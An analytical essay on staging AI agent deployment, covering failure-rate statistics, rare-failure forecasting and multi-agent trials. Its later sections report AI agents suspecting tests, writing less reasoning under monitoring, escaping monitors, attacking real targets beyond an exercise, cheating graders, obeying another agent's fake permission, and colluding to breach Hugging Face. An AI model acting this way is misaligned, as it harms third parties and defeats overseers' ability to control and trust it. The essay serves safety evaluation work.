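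Lifland welcomes the 14-day waiting period, partly as practice, but thinks it is far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. Their disagreement depends on how soon anyone will know how to make a superintelligent system safe, and a few weeks is too short a wait to find that out.

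The two-week wait also has a simpler problem as a stage of deployment. It limits harm while it lasts, but it works as a checkpoint only if someone can decide at the end that the model has failed. Anthropic could use the two weeks to let the model do real work with a person approving each action, and could decide beforehand which results would extend the wait. Its embedded evaluators would be well placed to observe this work.

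Employees are good test users because they know the previous model well, notice small changes and can walk over to the people who can fix a fault. The lab can also see far more of their work than of a customer's, so it can keep records that few customers could supply. For example, according to Anthropic's study of autonomy, Claude Code's success on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's employees doubled from August to December 2025, while the number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

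Anthropic's employees are much less useful as stand-ins for everyone else. Most are technically skilled, many do similar work, and they know better than a payroll clerk when to distrust the software. They also have a stake in its success. The shop allows a rough comparison, because the *Wall Street Journal* hosted a version of it in its newsroom in late 2025. Anthropic's employees had teased the agent and talked it into discounts, but the journalists set out to break it. They persuaded it to drop its prices to zero, and it gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish. When a chief executive agent was added to restore order, a reporter forged board documents stripping it of its authority, and the agents accepted them. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

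## How much can a small stage say about rare failures?

Anthropic's month-long trial of a shopkeeping agent revealed that the agent gave in to almost anyone who asked for a discount, because it did so all the time. The trial would almost certainly have missed a fault that affected one sale in 10,000. Such faults matter because an agent that passes its trial may go on to handle millions of cases.

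### What a clean record rules out

Surgeons met this problem when they took up keyhole operations and some reported no deaths, or even no complications at all. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded them that a complication missing from a series of operations can still happen in the next one. It recommended a simple rule from the statistician James Hanley for working out how large the risk could still be.

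Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that one case goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* cases in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a failure rate as implausible if it would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time, so the highest plausible rate after *n* cases without a failure solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

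Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This approximation, called the rule of three, works well for more than about 30 cases.

In Utah's acne pilot, a physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. If all 100 were sound, the system's error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. After 500 cases without an error, that limit would fall to 0.6 per cent, or one in 167. The state's older refill pilot requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, so the limit for each group would be 1.2 per cent if no errors were found.

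| Clean, independent cases | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but the trial can't show that it is. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure, and an agent that failed at that rate would still fail about 100 times in a million uses. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that near-perfect test scores hide the difference between a model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time and one that is right 99.999 per cent. In a million uses, the first fails 1,000 times and the second ten times.

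Few trials finish without a failure. After one failure, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and after two to about 6.3/*n*. The count also depends on what people call a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of uses, and repeats the calculation under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, while the broadest also counts gibberish.

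If neither of two versions of a model fails during a small stage, the results can't show which version fails less often. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, had a small model write code that compares two secret passwords, a task where the obvious solution can leak information through its running time. They also tested a version with extra training to avoid this mistake. In a typical set of 2,000 runs, neither version failed, so the runs didn't show whether the training had helped. It had helped, but they needed a few hundred thousand runs to establish this by counting failures directly.

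People seldom start from ignorance, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that anyone who has seen no failures should combine that record with what they already know. If experience with similar software counted as one failure in 1,000 earlier cases, 100 more cases without a failure would lower the estimated failure rate only to 1 in 1,100. But people are likely to disagree about which earlier experience is relevant to a new kind of agent, and a company that wants to expand its pilot has a reason to pick the encouraging examples.

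### When 500 cases count as 145

The rule of three treats cases as independent. But cases from the same site resemble each other, so the sample size needs the same correction as in a trial that randomises whole clinics. With *m* cases per site and a correlation of *r* between cases at the same site, the effective sample size of *n* cases is *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

Suppose a pilot has 500 clean cases, 50 from each of ten sites, and *r* is 0.05. The divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, so the 500 cases count as about 145 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 2 per cent, instead of 0.6 per cent. The same 500 cases would count as about 345 if they came evenly from 50 sites, but only about 19 if they came from one. This is why the Army learned so little about averages from its one digitised brigade.

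Running the pilot for longer cannot bring the limit below 1.5 per cent, because however many cases the ten sites handle, they never give more information than 10/0.05, or 200, independent ones. These figures are only a rough guide. Nobody can measure how strongly a failure clusters before it has occurred, so a company has to estimate *r* from more common faults.

Copies of one model also share their faults. Two clerks who misread a new invoice form will probably misread it in different ways, and one may ask the other for help, but a thousand copies of an agent are likely to make the same mistake on the same morning. A hundred failures in a million uses could therefore be spread over a year or all happen in one morning, and a company that could correct two a week might be overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

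A test with many runs may also cover very few situations. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when asked each one once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when asked each one 10,000 times.

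Rewording a request can also change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst rephrasing. Ten thousand harmless answers to the original wording would have been almost no evidence that the rephrased request was safe.

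Evidence also loses value when the supplier updates the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that first appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Fault-free conversations with the previous model could not have ruled this out.

Old cases are still evidence about the new version if it behaves much like the old one. A hospital might count each old case as half a new one, so that 500 old and 100 new cases without a failure would count as 350 and put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.9 per cent. The weight of one half is a judgement, and the hospital should choose it before seeing how the new version performs.

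### Looking at the results too often

Repeated checks can mislead a manager who compares an agent with the staff every week, just as they can mislead the sponsor of a drug trial. If the agent and the staff have the same error rate and the manager applies the usual 5 per cent significance test to all the results so far, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent after ten checks and 25 per cent after twenty. It approaches 100 per cent if the checks continue indefinitely.

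Something similar can happen when an agent has to complete a clean run before it gets more freedom. An agent that fails in 3 per cent of cases has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through a particular set of 100 without a failure. But if the count restarts after every failure, the agent will need about 670 cases on average to reach 100 clean ones in a row. Utah presumably lets a company that misses a benchmark try again, so the state should judge the whole record, including the failed attempts.

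Medical monitoring boards can choose between several sets of stricter thresholds. For a trial with five looks at the data, the statistician Stuart Pocock's rule sets a threshold of about 1.6 per cent at each look, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent. The O'Brien–Fleming rule is extremely strict at first and relaxes to about 4 per cent at the last look, so only an overwhelming result can stop the trial at an early look.

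For rare failures, a company can use a sequential test, of a kind that Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, which allows a look after every case. The company first names a failure rate it would accept, perhaps 1 in 1,000, and one it would not, perhaps 1 in 100. It then keeps a running score of how much better the unacceptable rate explains the results than the acceptable one:

1. The score starts at 1.
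2. Each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, which is 10.
3. Each clean case multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, which is about 0.991.
4. If the score reaches 20, the company stops the trial.
5. If the score falls to 1/20, the agent moves to the next stage.

An agent with no failures would move on after 332 cases. A single failure would delay that to 587 cases, and two failures within the first 179 cases would stop the trial. The chance of stopping an agent that fails at the acceptable rate is at most 1 in 20, as is the chance of advancing one that fails at the unacceptable rate, no matter how often anyone checks the results. The rule of three would require about 300 cases without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, so being able to check at any time adds only about 30 cases. The test assumes that cases are independent, so it would pass an agent too early if the agent had been tried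 at only a few sites.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A test of 500 cases is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in 100,000, whatever the stopping rule. In the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this by measuring how close a model comes to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of complying if someone asks again. The researchers call this chance the request's elicitation probability, and it can be informative even if every answer in the test was harmless.

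The method resembles the way engineers estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels:

1. Put some hundreds of requests to the model and estimate the elicitation probability, *p*, of each.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and keep the ten highest.
3. Plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare they are in the sample, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the rarity that matters after release, such as the worst request in 100,000.

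On such a line, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Then −ln *p* has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives 5.2 for the worst request in 10,000, or a chance of about 1 in 180, and then 3.9 for the worst in 100,000, or about 1 in 50.

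Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. A developer could use such forecasts to see that a failure is likely after release, but they are too coarse for a gate that permits a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and forbids 1 in 300. Most of the tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways.

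The method assumes that later requests will be of the same kinds and in the same proportions as those in the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this is false, but noted that attackers may change their requests in response to the model.

Later tests suggest the assumption matters a great deal. Angell and colleagues used a random 30 per cent of their 7,725 rephrased requests to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70 per cent, and their predictions were good. That was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rephrasings of the same question in both groups.

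In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used a harder test. They took toxic messages from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain how a forecast can go wrong when a test misses a kind of request. If one request in a hundred million makes a model likely to do something it should refuse, a test of a million requests will probably include none of them, while ten billion uses will include about a hundred. A line fitted to the common kinds of request may not predict failures on the missing one. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its worst cases easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error on the toxic messages by a factor of about three, but they warn that a model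 trained this way may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

Another approach estimates how often a model fails at a task the testers already know about. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blend the model with a less safe version, measure the failure rate in blends where the failure is common, and use those rates to estimate the original model's. They suspect that the straight line in the 2025 work may reflect the variety of the requests more than the variety of a model's answers. Reichherzer and colleagues used a related method, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With up to about 1,000 checked runs, they could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000.

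These methods need access to both versions of the model and to the probabilities behind their answers. A hospital that rents an agent has neither and would have to rely on its supplier. The estimates can also be wrong if the safer version fails in ways that the less safe one does not.

OpenAI has checked forecasts against what happened after release. Williams and colleagues made 60 forecasts for three models by replaying real conversations through each one. OpenAI later used the same method for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates seen after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for the calculator fault, which was 21 times as common as forecast, mainly because the replay did not reproduce the live system closely enough.

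For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming every fault would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. They did better for faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the ones developers most need to know about. But a replay will probably miss the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

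### What a small stage finds quickly

Common faults are much easier to find. A fault that affects 1 in 20 cases has a 99 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100 independent cases, and one that affects 1 in 100 has a 63 per cent chance.

Missing procedures can be discovered even faster, because one incident is often enough to reveal them. If a refund agent asks for approval at two in the morning and nobody is on duty, the company knows the next day that it needs a rule for approvals at night. In 1927, the British Army learned from a single motorcycle breakdown that its scouts had no reliable way to report.

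Near misses give some warning of failures that have not happened yet. Suppose employees check 500 proposed refunds and stop ten that would have gone to the wrong account. Someone who counted only losses would find none and put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.6 per cent. But if the agent had been paying refunds without approval, all ten would have gone out, a failure rate of 2 per cent. The company can learn this from the approval stage only if employees record what they stopped. An employee who corrects the account number and clicks "approve" may leave the same record as one who found nothing wrong.

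## Why might behaviour in a trial differ from behaviour afterwards?

If an agent gets 10 of 500 refunds wrong in a pilot, the company can expect a similar error rate next year only if conditions stay much the same. The pilot's participants may have been unusual, or the agent may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. Attackers who ignored the pilot may target the agent later, and a larger number of agents may interfere with one another. Running the same pilot for longer does not correct for any of these differences.

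### Unusual participants

Companies often ask for volunteers to try out new software, and volunteers tend to be curious about it and good with computers. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors a month, of which volunteers would catch 90 and ordinary staff would catch 60. If the workload stays the same, ten errors a month go uncaught during the pilot and 40 afterwards, although the agent has not changed. The company could avoid this surprise by choosing participants at random, so that the pilot includes some people who would rather not take part.

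Extra support, like the contractors' help for the digitised brigade of 1997, also makes a trial's results look better. A supplier's engineers may answer a pilot team's questions within minutes, but few suppliers can do that for a whole company. Withdrawing the extra help for the last month of a pilot would give some idea of how much the results depended on it.

People also behave differently when someone is watching, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. Srigley and colleagues measured it in 2014 in a Canadian hospital, where electronic sensors counted every use of the hand-cleaning dispensers while auditors openly watched the staff. Staff used each dispenser within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour, and each dispenser out of sight 1.48 times. In the weeks before the auditors came, staff had used the dispensers in the audited locations 1.07 times an hour. A hospital that relied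 on its auditors would have overestimated how often its staff cleaned their hands.

Employees who approve an agent's requests are in a similar position. During a pilot they know that a manager will read the records, so they probably check more carefully than they will a year later.

### An agent that suspects a test

AI models can also react to observation. Test awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is evaluating it. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its behaviour in tests will be better than its behaviour in deployment.

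AI models now commonly consider whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises tests that the British government's AI Security Institute ran on new models. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings.

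A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does, just as an employee may suspect that a strange email is the IT department's phishing exercise and still report it as she would a real one. Anthropic therefore looked for cases in which the suspicion affected a decision. It used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored the results. Its safety report says that awareness of a test shaped a definite choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the report barely estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

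Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic considers Mythos 5.2's real-world behaviour harder to predict because the model so often suspects it is being tested. Anthropic had previously written that test awareness had so far only modestly affected the behaviour of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5.

An evaluator could compare the runs in which a model suspects a test with those in which it doesn't. But if the model mentions that it may be in a test in 96 per cent of runs, 1,000 runs leave only about 40 for comparison, and 40 runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 7 per cent. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 without writing it down.

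Models also make the opposite mistake of taking real people for part of a test. In July 2026 the British institute gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise with a live internet connection and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

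The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

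Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which the behaviour of Claude models was more excusable. They had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Believing that nothing is real can thus make a model behave worse in a test than in real use, so simply marking every result down would not correct for test awareness.

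Observing an agent on real work partly addresses this problem. Real invoices come with missing pages and impatient customers, which test writers tend to leave out, so the agent has less reason to suspect a test. Even if it does suspect one, the company sees how it behaves in the job it will do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should rest less on tests before release and more on staged deployment and live monitoring.

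Observation doesn't remove the problem, because the agent may behave well only while watched, like the hospital staff near an auditor. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told about a monitor. Organisations usually check less in later stages, so an agent's conduct under full review may not last. Real work also rarely presents the most dangerous opportunities. An accounting agent might work for years before it comes across an unprotected password.

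Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In the least protected of their simulated environments, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused in 64 per cent of runs, so it succeeded in about one run in six. The researchers had told it to try to escape and switched off its safeguards, so the figure measures what it can do and is weak evidence of what it would do unprompted.

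### Attackers who wait until it pays

Most of the cost of attacking an AI agent comes at the start, when someone has to study the agent and prepare an attack. Each further target costs little. Suppose the preparation costs $20,000, the attack works on one user in a hundred, and each victim is worth $50. Against a pilot with 1,000 users, the attacker would collect $500, for a net loss of $19,500. The attack breaks even at 40,000 users, and with ten million users it brings in $5 million.

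A pilot without security incidents is poor evidence that an agent is secure, as with Anthropic's browser agent. Pilots at banks or ministries are an exception, since a single victim there may be worth millions to an attacker.

General release also lets attackers buy access and study the agent at their leisure, and any weakness they find probably affects every copy.

A weapon can perform worse in war than in a trial because opponents can adapt to it quickly. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite signals, was about 70 per cent effective when Ukraine first used it and about 6 per cent effective six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Tests on a firing range would have produced something like the first figure. Testers would have seen the later drop only if they had included an opponent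 with jammers, several weeks to experiment and a strong reason to defeat the shell.

A company can see some of this adaptation early by paying outsiders to attack a small pilot as if it were already large. The reward has to reflect the planned size of the deployment, because $500 for a working attack will attract about as much effort as a criminal would put into attacking a system with 1,000 users. The company also has to repeat the exercise, since attackers keep learning after each test ends.

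### Agents that meet other agents

A small pilot has too few agents to show how they affect one another. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Most of those pairs will never interact, but agents that share a budget, a calendar or a set of files will.

Agents can cause trouble for one another without any contact. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents each chose between two services, A and B, after learning that A had just completed a job. They could have finished eight jobs by splitting between the two, but none could see what the others chose. When all nine picked A, B went unused, and the group finished fewer jobs than it would have averaged if each agent had chosen at random with suitable odds. Choosing A was sensible given the evidence, so testing one agent alone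 would not have revealed the problem.

Members of a team can also each leave an important job to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents, all running on the same model, in which one managed eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

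The instructions required a program to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

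The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company could not have predicted its team's behaviour from a test of one agent, or even from the same team's record on another task.

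The transcripts suggest that teams caught fewer of the cases because their agents were less likely to run the finished program on real data and to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to repair it, often because the fault lay outside their own part. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Across all the models, single agents caught 24 points more of the cases than teams, and the difference shrank to 4 points when the analysis controlled for these behaviours. The analysis can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because they weren't randomly assigned. The link was also much weaker in the news task.

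Asking the agents to review one another's work or to talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy amounted to a small doctrine. The managing agent wrote a safety specification for the whole system and named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to enforce it by changing anyone's code. The lead alone worked well with some models, while the specification alone helped less, and less consistently.

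All nine agents in that study worked towards the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people. It compared one shared agent acting for every user with a team that had a separate agent for each user, in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, with separate agents that could message one another.

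| Setting | Separate agents | One shared agent | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 30% of the best possible value | 64% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Programmers rushing to merge repairs before a deadline | 81% of the best possible value | 92% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic | 70.5% booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | Stricter booking instructions |
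| Groups sharing a food order or a booking | Honoured one user's special request about half as often as the shared agent | About twice as often | Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages |

The number of agents mattered too. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 66 to 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole fall, but a company that tried the system with only four agents would have seen little of it.

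Remedies did not carry over well from one setting to another. A lead improved the use of the computing budget, but letting only a lead pay for group orders made almost no difference. When the researchers reran failed orders, 47 per cent succeeded with a lead and 45 per cent with no change. The agents had been paying before they read their messages, and blocking payment until they had read them raised the success rate to 73 per cent. In the clinic, better instructions took the separate agents to 95 per cent, well above the shared agent.

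Paliskara and colleagues wrote their scenarios to make users' requests conflict, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. The shared agent also had the advantage of seeing everyone's requests. Patients of one clinic might accept that, but two companies bidding for the same warehouse would not.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, unplanned cooperation among agents did real damage during a test. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents instead used an internal system as a message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for ways to pass the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that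 OpenAI never intended to release.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt was one of three outside investigators OpenAI gave access to. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face directly.

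There had been warnings for two months:

- **12 May.** During training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- **Late May.** An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to the message board. They decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
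- **4 and 5 July.** The agents' activity put the internal system out of action. Security staff closed a known weakness and later rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the message board, and the evaluations resumed.
- **8 July.** The agents had a new message board.
- **19 July.** Another alarm led OpenAI to the agents, and the next day it connected them with the attack on Hugging Face.

The first two entries rest on OpenAI's own account, because the period it set for the outside investigators did not reach back to May.

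By the end of May, OpenAI had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the outage in July did not know how much the agents were communicating. They repaired the system without dealing with the behaviour that had damaged it. The warning, like the British scouts' report in 1927, did not reach the people who needed it in time.

Tests of single agents would also have missed what the group could do. OpenAI writes that the agents achieved far more by sharing discoveries than any one of them might have alone. They also influenced one another's judgement. One agent stopped because an action looked unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted permission and a six-minute deadline. That agent might have passed a test for unauthorised actions if it had been tested alone. Other agents read the message board and refused to take part.

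The test itself led the agents to keep attacking Hugging Face. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it, so they continued the attack even though it did not raise their scores.

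The evaluation had fewer protections than OpenAI's public products. When OpenAI later ran the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI was also monitoring agents' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these evaluations. The trial was more dangerous than ordinary use would probably have been, and it put at risk a company that had never agreed to take part.

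OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. The company paused part of its training while it made these changes, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

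OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Such monitors also depend on reasoning that people can follow, and according to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reports that the reasoning of its newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly harder to monitor.

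The new rules for stopping may matter more, because on 27 June the alarm worked but the people who responded to it let the evaluation continue. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

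## How would an experimental unit for AI agents work, and who would judge it?

Before anyone starts work, an organisation that sets up an experimental unit for AI agents should write clear rules on who may stop a run of agents. OpenAI promised clearer rules on this only after its agents had broken into another company. The organisation also has to decide what it wants to find out and when it will act on the answer. Armies, drug developers and AI labs each have some of the necessary parts, but none has all of them.

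| Part | Where it comes from | Why the unit needs it |
|---|---|---|
| A question and a decision fixed in advance | Drug trials; RAND's advice to the Army | Supporters can't choose a flattering measure afterwards |
| A whole working organisation as host | Experimental units | Many faults lie between the tool and the people around it |
| Comparable teams without the agent | Drug trials | They show what would have happened anyway |
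| An adversarial team | Opposing forces; the labs' outside testers | Criminals have little reason to attack a small pilot |
| Independent data collection | Medical monitoring boards; the Pentagon's test office | Sponsors tend to judge their own projects kindly |
| Authority to rewrite procedures | Experimental units | Staff can correct a bad routine as soon as they find it |
| Stop rules | Drug trials; canary releases | Nobody has to argue about the limit during an emergency |
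| An end date | Drug trials | A pilot can otherwise become permanent by default |
| A plan for passing lessons on | Britain's manual of 1929, with its faults | Knowledge otherwise stays with the people who ran the trial |

Letting a team rewrite its procedures conflicts with keeping the trial's question fixed, because a team that changes its methods every week also changes what the trial measures. Surgeons who follow the IDEAL stages develop an operation first and compare it with the alternatives later. The same order would suit an agent, so teams could change their procedures freely for a set period and after that only on agreed dates.

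The host team should include its night shift and sceptics, whom a volunteer-only pilot would probably miss. It also needs spare capacity. The 9th Infantry Division had to stay ready for war while it experimented, and a team under similar pressure will probably drop record-keeping first.

### An invented example with twelve teams

This example uses a fictional company and invented figures. The company maintains billing and booking software for 300 clients. It has twelve teams of eight engineers, and each team puts about 50 changes a month into live systems. About one change in 100 causes a serious incident, meaning that a client loses data or goes without a service for more than an hour. The company is considering an agent that reads a fault report, looks for the cause, then writes and tests a repair.

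The company wants to know whether the agent, together with the procedures that teams write for it, shortens the time clients wait for a lasting repair without causing more serious incidents. At the end of the ninth month it will remove the agent, keep it as it is, or keep it and widen its permissions. The trial runs as follows:

1. For three months before the start, a small data office records the same measures for all twelve teams. It reports to the board's audit committee, and the head of engineering has no say over its staff or budget.
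2. During the last of those months, the agent works on real faults in shadow mode.
3. A public draw sorts the teams into six pairs and puts the pairs in order. One pair starts using the agent each month, as in a stepped-wedge trial.
4. For the first two months, the teams with the agent rewrite their procedures whenever they like and log every change. After that, changes take effect only on the first of the month.
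5. A hired security firm attacks the agent throughout, for instance by hiding instructions in fault reports. The company pays it what a working attack on all 300 clients would be worth.
6. After the sixth month the data office keeps counting for another three months, and then publishes its results inside the company.

More teams get access to the agents as the trial goes on, but the agents' permissions stay the same, because a person approves every change before it goes live. Teams still waiting for access keep any coding assistants they already have, so the baseline is the company's current way of working, which by 2026 probably includes some AI.

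The draw could have produced 12!/2⁶, or 7,484,400, different starting orders. If the agent made no difference, the order would not matter. The data office can test this by recalculating the apparent gain under thousands of other orders and counting how often it is at least as large as under the real one. If fewer than 5 per cent of those orders produce a gain that large, chance is a poor explanation for it.

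The trial is a much weaker test of safety. From the third month to the fifth, when procedures are fairly stable and some teams are still waiting for the agent, teams with the agent make about 1,200 changes and the others about 600. At the usual rate, they would have 12 and 6 serious incidents. If the agent doubled its teams' rate, the figures would be 24 and 6. But a split at least that lopsided would occur about 8 per cent of the time even if the agent were harmless, so the company could easily miss a doubling. It can strengthen the comparison with data from before the trial, as long as nothing else has changed since. It can also keep counting incidents after the trial ends.

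### Why to count lasting repairs

It would be easier to count the changes each engineer completes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that did this. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone has accepted. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

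The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The requests also grew larger, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues put the gain from AI at about 46 per cent. They treat the exact size as uncertain because developers chose when to start, and the early adopters had already been unusually productive. A random draw, like the one in the invented company, would remove that problem.

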